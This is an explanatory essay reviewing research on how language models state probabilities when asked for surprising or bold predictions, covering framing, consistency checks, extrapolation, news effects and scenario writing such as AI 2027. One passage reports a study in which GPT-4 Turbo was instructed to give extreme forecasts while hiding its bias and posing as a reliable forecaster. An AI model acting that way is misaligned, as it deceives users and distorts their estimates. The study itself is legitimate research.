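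*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* supports the idea that capable models are less sensitive to wording. It describes the same decision in different ways. A model might be told to act if it thinks the chance of an event is above 33.3%, to treat missing the event as twice as bad as a false alarm, or to act if it would accept a bet that wins two points when the event happens and loses one when it doesn't. These instructions are equivalent for someone who only wants the best average result.

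Weaker models often needed a higher probability to act when the decision was a bet. The paper reports that such effects are "largely absent" in the strongest models. It shows detailed thresholds for only three models, the strongest of which is GPT-5.6 Terra. These thresholds concern kidney disease screening, a social deduction game and the results of social science experiments.

This is good evidence that current models can stay consistent despite some changes in wording, but all of the instructions asked for the same decision. Someone who asks for a surprising prediction wants a different answer from someone who asks for a likely one. A model can be consistent about bets and costs and still overstate an event's probability to make a surprising answer more impressive.

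The wording of a request could also affect the stated probability indirectly, by changing the reasoning a model writes first. In the same paper, the researchers had DeepSeek V3.2 and a small Gemma model reason about the same case several times, then asked for a probability repeatedly after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the probabilities depended on which piece of reasoning the model had written. If a request for a surprise leads a model to write three paragraphs on how a coalition might split, those paragraphs could raise the probability it gives for a split, even if the word "surprising" has no direct effect.

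### Detecting a shift before the outcome is known

Most of these studies measured framing effects without waiting to see what happened, which is possible because two incompatible answers can't both be right. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) turned this idea into ten rules. One requires the probabilities of an event and its opposite to add up to 100%. Another requires two wordings of the same question to get the same probability, so it directly checks for framing effects.

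They measured violations by the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecaster. Suppose the model gives an early election a 4% chance under a plain framing and 15% under a surprising one. A trader could spend 4 cents on a ticket that pays $1 if there is an early election, and sell an identical ticket for 15 cents. Whatever happens, the payouts cancel and the trader keeps 11 cents.

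Paleka and colleagues used a market in which prices move as people trade. Applied to two answers *p* and *q* to the same question, their formula for the guaranteed profit becomes

−2 · log(√(*pq*) + √((1 − *p*)(1 − *q*))).

This measure is about 0.039 for forecasts of 4% and 15%, well above the 0.01 threshold for a violation, but only about 0.012 for 50% and 61%, which are also 11 points apart. The check is therefore more sensitive to rare events than the Brier score, where misstating a forecast by 11 points adds the same expected penalty whatever the true probability.

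Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, applied a related method to forecasts of the next day's share prices. A Dutch book is a set of bets that makes money whatever happens. In one case, a model gave a 40.0% chance of a moderate fall and a 38.3% chance of a moderate rise, but an 81.7% chance of one or the other. The first two add up to 78.3%, so a trader could buy a bet on each, sell a bet on the combination and keep about 3 cents per dollar of payout.

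The guaranteed profit ranged from about 0.2 cents per dollar of bets for GPT-OSS-120B to about 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. Adding irrelevant details to the request could make GPT-OSS-120B's answers about ten times as inconsistent, so text without evidence can disturb a model's probabilities. The result doesn't show that such text pushes them in a particular direction, because random errors would also make the answers inconsistent.

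Andrews and Sarkar found that GPT-OSS-120B's answers became more consistent when they gave it the base rate, meaning how often past returns had fallen in each range. Its answers became much less consistent when they told it to work out the base rate itself by counting the past returns, then adjust from there.

More consistent models also tend to be more accurate. The rank correlation between inconsistency and Brier score was 0.91 across Andrews and Sarkar's 15 models, and Paleka and colleagues found correlations above 0.9 for some of the consistency rules they tested. But making a model's forecasts more consistent doesn't necessarily make them more accurate. Paleka and colleagues built a program that adjusted forecasts to remove contradictions, and it reduced violations of the rules it was designed for but didn't improve accuracy, or consistency on other rules.

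A model's probabilities can also be consistent with each other and still be wrong. The tilted probabilities for the government, which put a collapse at 50%, add up to 100%. If a model reported them as its forecast, and every question used the surprising framing, checking that the four outcomes add up would not reveal the distortion. To find it, someone would have to compare the answers with those from a plain request.

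### Has anyone tested "surprising" against "likely"?

No published study seems to compare the probabilities that models state when asked for "likely" predictions and when asked for "surprising" ones on the same resolved questions. We therefore don't know how large the effect is, or whether the strongest current models show it at all.

The 38-prompt study comes close in method, since it kept the questions fixed and scored the answers against real outcomes. But its prompts were meant to make the forecasts more accurate, or at least to make the models try harder. Their small effect doesn't show what would happen with an instruction that gives the model a reason to favor one kind of outcome. The study also used models from 2024, and the evidence on decisions and conjunction errors suggests that newer ones are less easily swayed.

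In these experiments, the researchers chose the events and the models only estimated their probabilities. When a user asks for a surprising prediction, the model also chooses the event, and it can choose a surprising one without changing any of its probability estimates.

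## Do forecasts err toward too much change or too little?

Models have erred toward both too much change and too little, even when the request was neutral. An older model gave most events low probabilities, while newer ones have sometimes predicted that rapid growth would continue far beyond the point where it stopped. A model can also overestimate the chance of a collapse in response to a neutral request, so attributing every error in a surprising prediction to the word "surprising" overstates the effect of framing.

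### An early habit of expecting "no"

Pratt and colleagues tested PaLM 2, a Google model whose training data ended in July 2022, on events from Google's internal prediction market. PaLM 2 gave the events an average probability of 25%, compared with 33% on the market. Its Brier score was slightly better than the market's (0.122 against 0.133), but most of the events didn't happen, so a model could score well by giving low probabilities to everything.

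The researchers then reworded each event as its opposite. On average, PaLM 2's probabilities for an event and its opposite added up to only about 86%, rather than 100%. The model was evidently giving low probabilities to whichever outcome the question named, whereas most of the 2026 models in *OptimismBench* gave probabilities that added up to more than 100%. PaLM 2's probabilities rose when it had to explain its reasons before answering.

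In another check, Pratt and colleagues gave equal weight in the score to events that happened and events that didn't. The market then beat the model, 0.175 to 0.196, where lower is better. This is weaker evidence than the reworded questions because weighting scores by outcome rewards exaggeration, as in the forecaster's dilemma.

### Forecasting a range of values

Many forecasts are about a quantity, such as next year's inflation rate or the number of people who will catch a disease. A forecaster can express uncertainty with quantiles, which are values that the outcome has a stated chance of falling at or below. If the forecaster's 90% quantile for measles cases is 5,000, the forecaster thinks there is a 90% chance of 5,000 cases or fewer.

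Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, asked about 30 models for five quantiles: 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90%. They scored the answers with the continuous ranked probability score,

CRPS = ∫ (*F*(*z*) − **1**[*z* ≥ *y*])² d*z*.

Here *F*(*z*) is the forecast probability that the outcome will be *z* or less, and *y* is the actual outcome. **1**[*z* ≥ *y*] is 1 if *z* is at least as large as the outcome and 0 otherwise. For any single *z*, the squared difference between *F*(*z*) and **1**[*z* ≥ *y*] is the Brier score for the question "Will the outcome be *z* or less?" The continuous score adds up these Brier scores over all possible values of *z*. Lower scores are better. If a forecaster names one value with certainty, the score is the distance between that value and the outcome.

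The models ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.6. Merrill and colleagues ranked them by general capability, using an index that combines many benchmarks, and compared this ranking with the models' forecasting accuracy. A rank correlation of +1 would mean that more capable models always forecast better, and −1 that they always forecast worse.

### Growth that suddenly stops

The clearest test used 50 simulated epidemics. Infections grew exponentially until a public health measure reduced transmission, then peaked and fell. The models received 60 days of the growth as unlabeled numbers and forecast up to 210 days ahead. The correlation between capability and accuracy was −0.62, so more capable models tended to make worse forecasts.

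The correlation was +0.61 in a control test where the numbers rose in a straight line before a similar fall. It was also positive (+0.70) when the fall was permanent. A crash alone therefore didn't put capable models at a disadvantage. They did worse when a crash followed accelerating growth, because they raised their upper estimates to match the acceleration but left their lower estimates about the same.

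The models forecast too much change in the number of infections but too little change in the trend, so whether they erred toward too much change depends on which of the two is the starting point.

Real measles data showed a similar pattern. Merrill and colleagues used 1,339 series of weekly cases in US states from 1928 to 1962, before the vaccine. They included every season with enough data and cases, rather than selecting dramatic reversals. More capable models were better at forecasting two weeks ahead (+0.64) but worse at 20 weeks (−0.41, 95% interval −0.69 to −0.03). They had no such disadvantage on influenza, which grew less explosively.

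In the measles test, the models usually forecast too few cases. At 16 weeks, the number of cases should have stayed below the models' 90% quantiles 90% of the time, but on average it did so only 21% of the time. The more capable models underestimated less often, but some of their overestimates were enormous. Three of them had average scores above 100,000 (lower is better), while three older Mistral models, among the best forecasters in the test, averaged about 400.

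Models sometimes extrapolated growth even when they could identify reasons it might stop. When Claude Opus 4.6 forecast Brazilian prices during the hyperinflation of 1985–1989, it wrote that a currency reform could stabilize them but still followed the trend. Its median estimates were about seven million times too high. In a separate check, four models correctly identified the economic crisis in 46 of 48 questions about episodes of hyperinflation, but naming the country and period in the forecasting request left the correlation for hyperinflation unchanged. For COVID-19, naming the country and start date changed the correlation from −0.49 to +0.39.

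Post-training can also make the problem worse. Merrill and colleagues had base and post-trained versions of two Llama 3.1 models continue the simulated series. At 210 days, the post-trained version's error was at least ten times as large as the base version's in 41% of the epidemics for the smaller model and 63% for the larger one. No straight-line series showed such an increase. The prompts contained only numbers, with no instructions that encouraged dramatic forecasts.

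Merrill and colleagues chose their COVID-19, housing and hyperinflation data because a reversal had already happened, so those tests can't measure how often models fail this way in ordinary use. Most of the models also ran with little or no reasoning, though allowing three of them to reason more barely changed their long-range measles forecasts.

### Why yes-or-no scores missed the problem

Suppose two places each have 1,000 measles cases a week. Twenty weeks later, one has 5,000 and the other still has 1,000. A cautious forecaster and a bold one each gave both places the same forecast:

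| | Cautious forecaster | Bold forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 90% chance of 1,000 cases, 10% chance of 3,000 | 50% chance of 1,000 cases, 50% chance of 1,000,000 |
| Average Brier score for "More than 2,000 cases?" | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| Average continuous score | 1,820 | 249,750 |

Lower is better for both scores. The bold forecaster scores better on the yes-or-no question of whether there will be more than 2,000 cases, where predictions of 3,000 and a million both count as "yes". The continuous score also depends on how far the forecast was from the outcome, and there the bold forecaster does about 137 times worse.

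Merrill and colleagues found the same kind of disagreement in forecasts about civilizations in the strategy game Freeciv. For quantities that could fall sharply, such as a civilization's treasury, the correlation between capability and accuracy was −0.51 with the continuous score. The correlation was +0.50 when the researchers converted the same forecasts into yes-or-no answers about whether the value would be above the median.

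Both scores are valid, but they suit different uses. A user who only wants to know whether cases will pass 2,000 should prefer the bold forecaster in this example, but a hospital deciding how many beds to prepare should not. A yes-or-no score suits a question such as whether a government will collapse. Asking how high inflation could go is riskier because the answer can overshoot by any amount.

### News that makes a rumor look like a plan

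News stories may also lead models to forecast too much change. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (Karkar and Chopra, 2026) tested four models on 150 questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites, with and without ten extracts from earlier news stories. One question asked whether US tariffs on China would be above 150% by the end of June 2025. Without the news, one model correctly answered no with 85% confidence. Given headlines that tariffs were "likely" to rise to 150%, it answered yes with 65% confidence.

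Karkar and Chopra call this rumor overweighting, because the model treated speculation about a policy as if the policy were coming. They also describe a case of recency bias, in which a model correctly predicted that the S&P 500 wouldn't be above 6,050 on a particular day, but changed its answer after reading about record highs.

The news wasn't harmful overall. Averaging the results for the four models gives an accuracy of 64% without it and 62% with it, but the effect varied by subject:

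| Subject | Accuracy without news | Accuracy with news |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | 47% | 59% |
| Sports | 52% | 59% |
| Politics | 67% | 68% |
| Geopolitics | 85% | 80% |
| Technology | 68% | 58% |
| Entertainment | 63% | 49% |

With only 25 questions per subject, the smaller differences could easily be due to chance. GPT-5, the newest of the four, was the only one that became more accurate overall with the news, improving from 63% to 66%. (The paper's Brier scores are hard to interpret. For GPT-4.1's geopolitics answers without news, it reports 88% accuracy and a Brier score of 0.40, but the score couldn't exceed 0.34 if every "yes" came with a probability above 50% and every "no" with one below. Some models may have stated their confidence in the answer instead of the probability of "yes".)

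People are also tempted to overreact. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* reports that after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, futures traders swung toward betting that the US Federal Reserve would stop raising interest rates, while superforecasters barely changed their forecasts and turned out to be right. Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters, so it had a reason to choose a flattering example.

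### Forecasts of AI that were too cautious

Caution would have improved many of the forecasts above, but it has served people badly when predicting AI. In October 2026, Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened:

| What people forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd's own forecast, higher than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
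| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd's own forecast, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help by the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
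| AI solves a famous open mathematics problem | Around 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, while company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd had given AI only a 7% chance of solving a famous mathematics problem by December 2027.

Some cautious forecasts were accurate. Most forecasters expected no large effects from AI on economic output or employment by now, and Todd reports that they were right. Todd's own prediction of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high.

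The six rows also aren't six independent failures. AI progress sped up in 2024, and anyone who expected it to slow down again would have been too pessimistic about most of them. Todd chose which forecasts to discuss, so the table can't be used to estimate an error rate for AI forecasts in general.

Even a forecast that seemed extreme could be too cautious in places. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress was at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, their scenario of very rapid progress, and they raised the estimate to about 75% in July. Yet the scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion, according to Todd.

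Following an accelerating trend was therefore a mistake for the simulated epidemics but would have been right for AI. Forecasters can't tell from the shape of a curve whether the causes of growth will last. An epidemic eventually stops growing even if nobody intervenes, because the disease runs out of people to infect. Todd's case for continued AI progress rested on four causes, including larger training runs and more computation at the time of answering, which all seemed likely to keep working for several years.

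### Two base rates for one prediction

Telling a model to start from a base rate made little difference in the 38-prompt study, and it doesn't tell the model which past cases to count. Suppose the head of an AI company predicts that AI will pass a difficult exam by the end of next year, and most independent forecasters agree.

One reference class is bold public predictions about AI. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 12 of what it calls the "loudest" ones. Five had been settled by August 2026, and only one of those had come true, a base rate of 20%. Another reference class is what typical forecasters expected AI to achieve by a certain date. AI met the expectations on time in all six rows of Todd's table, a base rate of 100%.

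Six cases are too few to justify certainty. A simple correction for small samples adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each class, which changes the base rates to 2/7 (about 29%) and 7/8 (about 88%). The prediction belongs to both classes, so counting more carefully won't settle which rate to use.

The one success in the ledger was a prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which is also an exam. The failures included predictions that AI would make radiologists obsolete and that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. This is very weak evidence that the exam prediction deserves the higher base rate, because it rests on one success, and anyone can find a favorable reference class after seeing which predictions succeeded.

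The two records also conflict less than you would think from the percentages. Todd found that company leaders' predictions would have worked well if people had allowed six to 18 months for anything promised in six. A prediction that comes true a few months late counts as a failure in the ledger, but it is still a good guide to where AI is heading.

If both classes still seem equally relevant, averaging the two base rates gives 58%. Todd made a similar compromise in early 2025, when it was unclear whether the faster trend would last, and the resulting forecasts were too low. Even so, when two probabilities are equally credible, their average has the best expected Brier score, though it may look too cautious or too bold afterwards.

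### When to leave the base rate

In *Against "Nothing Ever Happens"*, Zucker accepts that "things continue roughly as they were" is a reasonable default for most questions, but argues that it fails for events with little precedent. On 31 January 2020, the news site Vox asked whether the new coronavirus would become a deadly pandemic and answered "No." A week later, Vox reporter Kelsey Piper wrote that too little was known to reassure people. Piper had privately told relatives to prepare for quarantine, but held back in print to avoid sounding alarmist.

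Zucker also separates the chance of a disaster from the need to prepare for one. If an asteroid had a 10% chance of hitting Earth, people should prepare for it, but a forecaster should still say 10%. An assistant can likewise say that a government collapse would be important without making it sound probable.

When a usable base rate exists, how far a forecast should move from it depends on how much more often the new evidence appears before the event than when the event doesn't happen. In the running example, an early election has a 4% chance, so the odds are 4 to 96. Suppose a coalition partner calls for a no-confidence vote in half of the years with an early election, but in only 2% of other years. The evidence is then 25 times as common before an early election, and multiplying the odds by 25 gives 100 to 96, or a probability of about 51%.

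A rumor should change the forecast less. If newspapers call an early election "likely" in 80% of the years that have one and 20% of the years that don't, such a report multiplies the odds by only four, raising the probability from 4% to about 14%. A model that read "likely" in a headline and answered 65% would be treating the journalist's guess as its own forecast.

By the same rule, the assistant should not adjust its forecast in response to a request for excitement if users are just as likely to type "surprise me" whether or not an election is coming. If a user asks for drama because of a story in that morning's paper, the story is evidence, and the assistant can look it up and judge how much it should change the forecast.

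A forecaster also has good reason to depart from a base rate when the past cases no longer resemble the present one. If the country had just changed its constitution to let the prime minister call an election at any time, the old 4% would be a poor starting point even without a rumor.

### How accurate are current models?

The best AI systems now forecast about as well as expert human forecasters on several public tests, including the Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench. In October 2025, the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for superforecasters. The trend pointed to equal accuracy in late 2026.

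That point may have come slightly early. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy. The top system, from Cassi AI, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. It was also the first system from a named team to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites.

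Good Judgment objected that the superforecasters' results came from 2024, when they worked mostly alone and seldom updated their forecasts. The institute acknowledges that its comparison with the 2024 results becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment also pointed out that models see market prices for some questions and may copy them. In an earlier analysis, GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was shown.

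Dominus (2026) found in *The Copier Line* that none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench had clearly beaten those market prices by August 2026, after allowing for the number of comparisons. The superforecasters' median and one of Cassi's systems came closest. If a model matches the superforecasters on these questions, that may therefore show only that both stayed close to a good market price.

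Metaculus avoids relying on old human results by running new contests between people and AI systems. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The professionals had led by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026. In the summer contest, four of the professionals still beat every individual bot.

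Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. By August 2026, AI agents held five of the top ten places in another Metaculus contest, and he had changed his mind (de Neufville, 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*).

These results come from specialized systems at their best and may not apply to an assistant that someone asks for a bold prediction. In the summer Metaculus contest, a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12.08 points. ForecastBench's July results didn't include quantile forecasts, which the institute planned to add in the fall, so equal accuracy on that benchmark doesn't show that models have stopped overshooting when rapid growth ends.

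A forecast can be weak because the model lacks evidence or because it misjudges the probability given the evidence it has. In *ALPHABET*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to search for news and forecast the same events on several dates, rewarding it for accurate probabilities. The training improved both its searches and its use of the results. On one set of questions, it picked the right outcome 50.5% of the time, up from 41.6%.

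The researchers also found that a common step in reinforcement learning can distort a model's probabilities, even when nobody rewards the model for being interesting. The step divides each reward by how much the rewards vary across the model's attempts. Because that variation depends on which outcome occurred, some outcomes count for more than they should. Including the step made the probabilities worse but left the model about as good at picking the most likely outcome, so testing only its top choices would not have revealed the problem.

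## How should an assistant answer a user who asks for exciting predictions?

An assistant that forecasts as well as the experts can still leave its users with poor estimates, because they may trust a good story or an unusual number too much. How it should answer therefore depends on how people use its answers. In one large trial, researchers deliberately made an assistant forecast badly and gave it to people.

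### An assistant built to be wrong

Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, had 991 people forecast six numbers for the end of 2023, including the dollar's price in rubles and the number of commercial flights worldwide. Everyone had a chatbot to consult. One group had GPT-4 Turbo with instructions to work like a superforecaster and start from base rates. Another group had the same model with instructions to ignore base rates, take an extreme position, admit no uncertainty and give a forecast that was "never the standard or expected forecast". It also had to hide its bias and pose as a forecaster with an excellent record. The control group had an older, weaker model that gave no forecasts.

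The biased instructions resemble a request for a bold prediction, except that the users hadn't asked for one. When the researchers asked both GPT-4 Turbo assistants for forecasts directly, the biased one was further from the truth on all six questions, and always too high. Its forecasts were 46% too high for the number of flights and 471% too high for the number of migrants reaching Europe by sea. The careful assistant's forecasts were off by 4% and 20%.

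The table shows how accurate the people were. Lower numbers are better, and an error of 1 equals one standard deviation of the control group's errors on that question.

| | Control | Careful assistant | Biased assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean error, all six questions | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Mean error without the Bitcoin question | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Median-based error, all six questions | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
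| Median-based error without the Bitcoin question | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.28 |

On average, people with the biased assistant did about as well as people with the careful one, and both groups beat the control group. The trial's main result therefore doesn't support a simple warning that bold forecasts make people less accurate.

One question, about the computing power of the Bitcoin network, explains much of the tie. Many people seem to have entered something like the price of a bitcoin instead, which was far too low. The median answer from users of the biased assistant was about 100,000 times higher than the other groups' medians, and so closer to the truth. Without this question, the careful assistant came out ahead. But the researchers decided to drop it only after seeing the results, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the planned one.

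We also can't learn much about people working alone from the comparison with the control group, because that group had a chatbot that refused to forecast. Someone with no idea how many flights there are can benefit from any number of roughly the right size, even one that is 46% too high. But a user asking whether a government will collapse already knows that the probability is between 0% and 100%, and needs to know whether it is nearer to 1% or 15%. An inflated number is much less likely to help with that.

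The medians are more worrying. Without the Bitcoin question, the biased assistant's users had a lower mean error than the control group but nearly twice the median-based error. Perhaps the assistant kept some people from making wild guesses but pulled the typical answer in the wrong direction. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) describes AI-assisted forecasting as a new kind of social influence, because many people privately consult the same source. If assistants give everyone the same few surprising predictions, the users' errors won't cancel out.

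People didn't simply copy the assistant. On the flights question, users of the biased assistant were more accurate than users of the careful one, even though its own forecast was much worse. A smaller experiment measured how far people move toward advice. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), 69 people made forecasts and then revised them after seeing a recommendation. Their final forecasts gave a weight of 0.55 to a personal AI, the same as to a human expert. If that weight applied to probabilities, a user who thought a collapse had a 2% chance and then read "15%" would end up at 2 + 0.55 × 13, or about 9%. (Another way of calculating the weight gave 0.41, which would put the user at about 7%.)

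### Stories beside a forecast

A user who asks for excitement usually gets a story, with or without a number. In *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental*, Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019) tested how stories affect sales forecasts. They showed 68 business students charts of the past 20 weeks' demand for six phones and tablets, and asked them to forecast the next week's demand. The researchers had generated the figures at random around an average of 125 units, with no trend, so the best forecast was always 125.

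Some students also read an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario for each product. In one pair, the phone was getting good reviews, but the company had fallen out with the supplier of a key part. Students without scenarios missed by 16.9 units on average, compared with 24.3 for those who read mildly worded scenarios and 23.4 for those who read strongly worded ones. The students with scenarios also made worse decisions about how many units to produce.

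The scenarios seem to have made the students read too much into the latest figure. For products with fairly steady sales, a final week 10 units above average raised forecasts by about 11 units in the group without scenarios and about 15 in the other groups. Goodwin and colleagues suggest that the two opposite stories didn't balance each other because the students took whichever one fitted the latest change as confirmation and discounted the other.

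Readers rated the scenarios above 4 out of 5 for usefulness in forecasting, so a satisfied user may still have been misled. It also made no detectable difference whether a scenario said that demand might be "slightly higher" or that the company strongly expected it to rise. Perhaps few readers will notice, then, when an assistant uses words like "could" to signal a low probability.

Giving readers more scenarios isn't a dependable remedy. Goodwin, Gönül and colleagues (2019), in *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting*, asked people what would happen if a best or worst case came true. People who had also seen the opposite case gave more extreme answers and were more confident in them. Explaining how a plausible rival might finish first did remove the inflation in the baseball experiment, but those fans were judging how likely an outcome was, not what would follow if it happened.

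Studies also disagree about whether scenarios make people more confident. In *Scenarios as channels of forecast advice*, Önkal, Sayim and Gönül (2013) gave people a model's forecast with a best-case scenario, a worst-case one, both or neither. Goodwin and colleagues report that the scenarios made those participants more confident, but found no change in confidence in their own study. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2017) also found no change in the three experiments with field experts that they describe in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*. But the experts' opinion of an investment did change according to how it fared in the scenario they had considered.

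### AI 2027

The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, shows how hard it is to stop people from reading a story as a forecast. In it, AI systems take over AI research and become far more capable than any human during 2027. In one ending, systems with goals of their own kill almost everyone in 2030. In the other, the leading company slows down and keeps its AI under control.

Eli Lifland, one of the writers, said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026), that the team wanted the story to be as plausible as possible for something so detailed. On the biggest questions, such as whether AI would turn out to be misaligned, they wrote what they thought most likely. Then they added details they knew were improbable. For instance, they gave the AI systems specific goals that Lifland recalled thinking had perhaps a 10% or 20% chance of being exactly right.

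A scenario that covers several years may need some surprises to be realistic, even though each one is unlikely. Lifland gives the example of an extraordinary event that has a 3% chance of happening each month. The most likely story for any single month doesn't include it, but there is about a 52% chance that it happens at least once over two years. Always choosing the most likely next step therefore wouldn't have made the story realistic, and Lifland thinks the team probably should have included more strange events.

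The year in the title of *AI 2027* caused the most confusion. When the team started writing, lead author Daniel Kokotajlo thought there was a 50% chance that AI would reach the story's main milestone by 2027. By publication, his median had moved to 2028, though he still considered 2027 the most likely single year. When the team announced the scenario in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, they answered "Sort of no" to the question of whether they really expected things to move this fast.

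The most likely year and the median year can be years apart. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 5% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 18% in 2028, 12% in 2029 and 45% later. The most likely year is 2027, but the milestone has a 75% chance of arriving after that, and the median is 2029, when the cumulative probability first passes 50%. A story set in 2027 would be reasonable, but a reader who expected the milestone that year would probably be wrong.

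Several newspapers made that mistake or a related one. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* says they implied the writers had been confident about 2027, then compared that year, which the writers had considered most likely, with newer medians. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AI that outperforms top human experts at almost every mental task moved from 2028 to December 2030. Counting from 2027 instead of 2028 would make the delay look a year longer.

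The writers had stated their uncertainty several times in the text, and they wrote two endings partly because they worried that a single one would make them look too confident. When they later published a forecasting model, they showed results based on Lifland's assumptions on its website and labeled them that way beside the graphs, but journalists still attributed the results to Kokotajlo. The team then made Kokotajlo's forecast the default. That is probably a better fix than a larger label, because it changes what people see first.

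In *My AI Predictions for 2027*, Lunt accepts that the writers admitted they were highly uncertain but still calls the presentation misleading. Lunt compares it to someone claiming to have no firm idea when they will die, then naming the date and time to the second. The comparison is a little unfair, since a detailed scenario has to name dates. But the supporting research ran to 193 pages, and Lunt is right that so much precision can look like confidence, even with a disclaimer.

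Nobody knows what share of readers misunderstood *AI 2027*, because the known cases are articles and posts that attracted attention. But those cases show that a truthful disclaimer doesn't always prevent misunderstanding, even among people who write about the subject professionally.

### Scenarios that aren't meant to be likely

*Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) describes scenario planning as a way to prepare for the future without trying to forecast it. Professional planners usually write three to five stories about how the present could develop. Each story must be plausible, meaning it could happen, but it doesn't have to be likely. It should also be consistent, matter to the decision at hand and challenge what the organization expects. Planners treat the stories in a set as equally plausible, so they have no reason to attach probabilities to them.

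The best-known example comes from the oil company Shell. In the early 1970s, its planners wrote one group of scenarios in which oil-producing countries restricted supply and another in which growth continued without a crisis. When an embargo came in 1973, Shell's managers had already thought about how to respond. The exercise would have been worthwhile even if the planners had considered an embargo unlikely, because one would be so costly.

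Abdelwahed and colleagues also wrote a program that generates scenarios automatically. Starting from the situation on 1 January 2021, it produced stories about six countries that included wars between five of the 15 possible pairs. Three wars broke out among these countries over the next five years, and the stories had included all three. Such coverage is useful for someone who wants to prepare, but the program doesn't rank its stories by likelihood, so a reader in 2021 couldn't have used them to tell which wars to expect.

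An assistant can write this kind of scenario for a user who asks what could bring down a government. But scenario planners discuss their stories with people who know the stories aren't forecasts, and a user who types "surprise me" may not know that.

### What developers and intelligence agencies ask for

The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 includes rules that bear on the difference between a story and a forecast. Its honesty rules apply to sincere assertions, which are claims that the model puts forward as true. Brainstorming, persuasive writing and role-play that the user has set up don't count as lying. Anthropic also asks Claude to be calibrated about how confident it is.

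By this standard, an assistant asked for a story may write that the prime minister resigns in June, and a character may even call the resignation certain. But if the assistant then tells the user that a resignation has a 15% chance, it is making a sincere claim, however playful the request was, and the probability should match the one the model would give if asked plainly.

The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's rules for its models, ranked a confident right answer first and a hedged right answer second. They ranked a confident wrong answer last, below a hedged wrong answer and no answer at all. An assistant that flatly predicts the collapse of the imaginary government will give the worst kind of answer 99 times out of 100.

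Neither rule settles how to express a small chance. US intelligence agencies have a standard for this, called ICD 203, which ties phrases to ranges of probability:

| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

The standard also tells analysts not to put the likelihood of an event and their confidence in the analysis in the same sentence. An assistant can easily break this rule by writing "I'm fairly confident that the government could fall." This sounds like a high probability, but it may mean only that the assistant is sure a fall is possible.

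A shared vocabulary like this prevents some misunderstandings, but it is too coarse for surprising predictions. An early election (4%) and a collapse (1%) would both have "almost no chance", though the election is four times as likely. If a model inflated the election to 15%, the phrase would change only to "very unlikely", and few users would notice that the probability had almost quadrupled. Users also wouldn't know what range each phrase covers unless the assistant explained it. For rare events, a number such as "about 4%, or one year in 25" is clearer.

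### From the request to the answer

The assistant first has to judge whether the user wants fiction, exploration or a forecast. "Write a thriller about a government that falls" is a request for fiction. "What could bring this government down?" is a request for possibilities, and "What's your boldest prediction for next year?" is a request for a forecast, though perhaps not a very serious one. If the request is ambiguous, it is safer to assume that the user wants a forecast and include a probability. Reading an unnecessary probability takes a few seconds, but a user who isn't given one may think an unlikely event is as likely as not.

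The assistant should estimate the probabilities before writing any story, because the reasons given in a story could influence a later estimate. It can look up the base rate and adjust it for current evidence. A developer could also have the model make the estimate in a separate conversation that doesn't contain the word "surprising".

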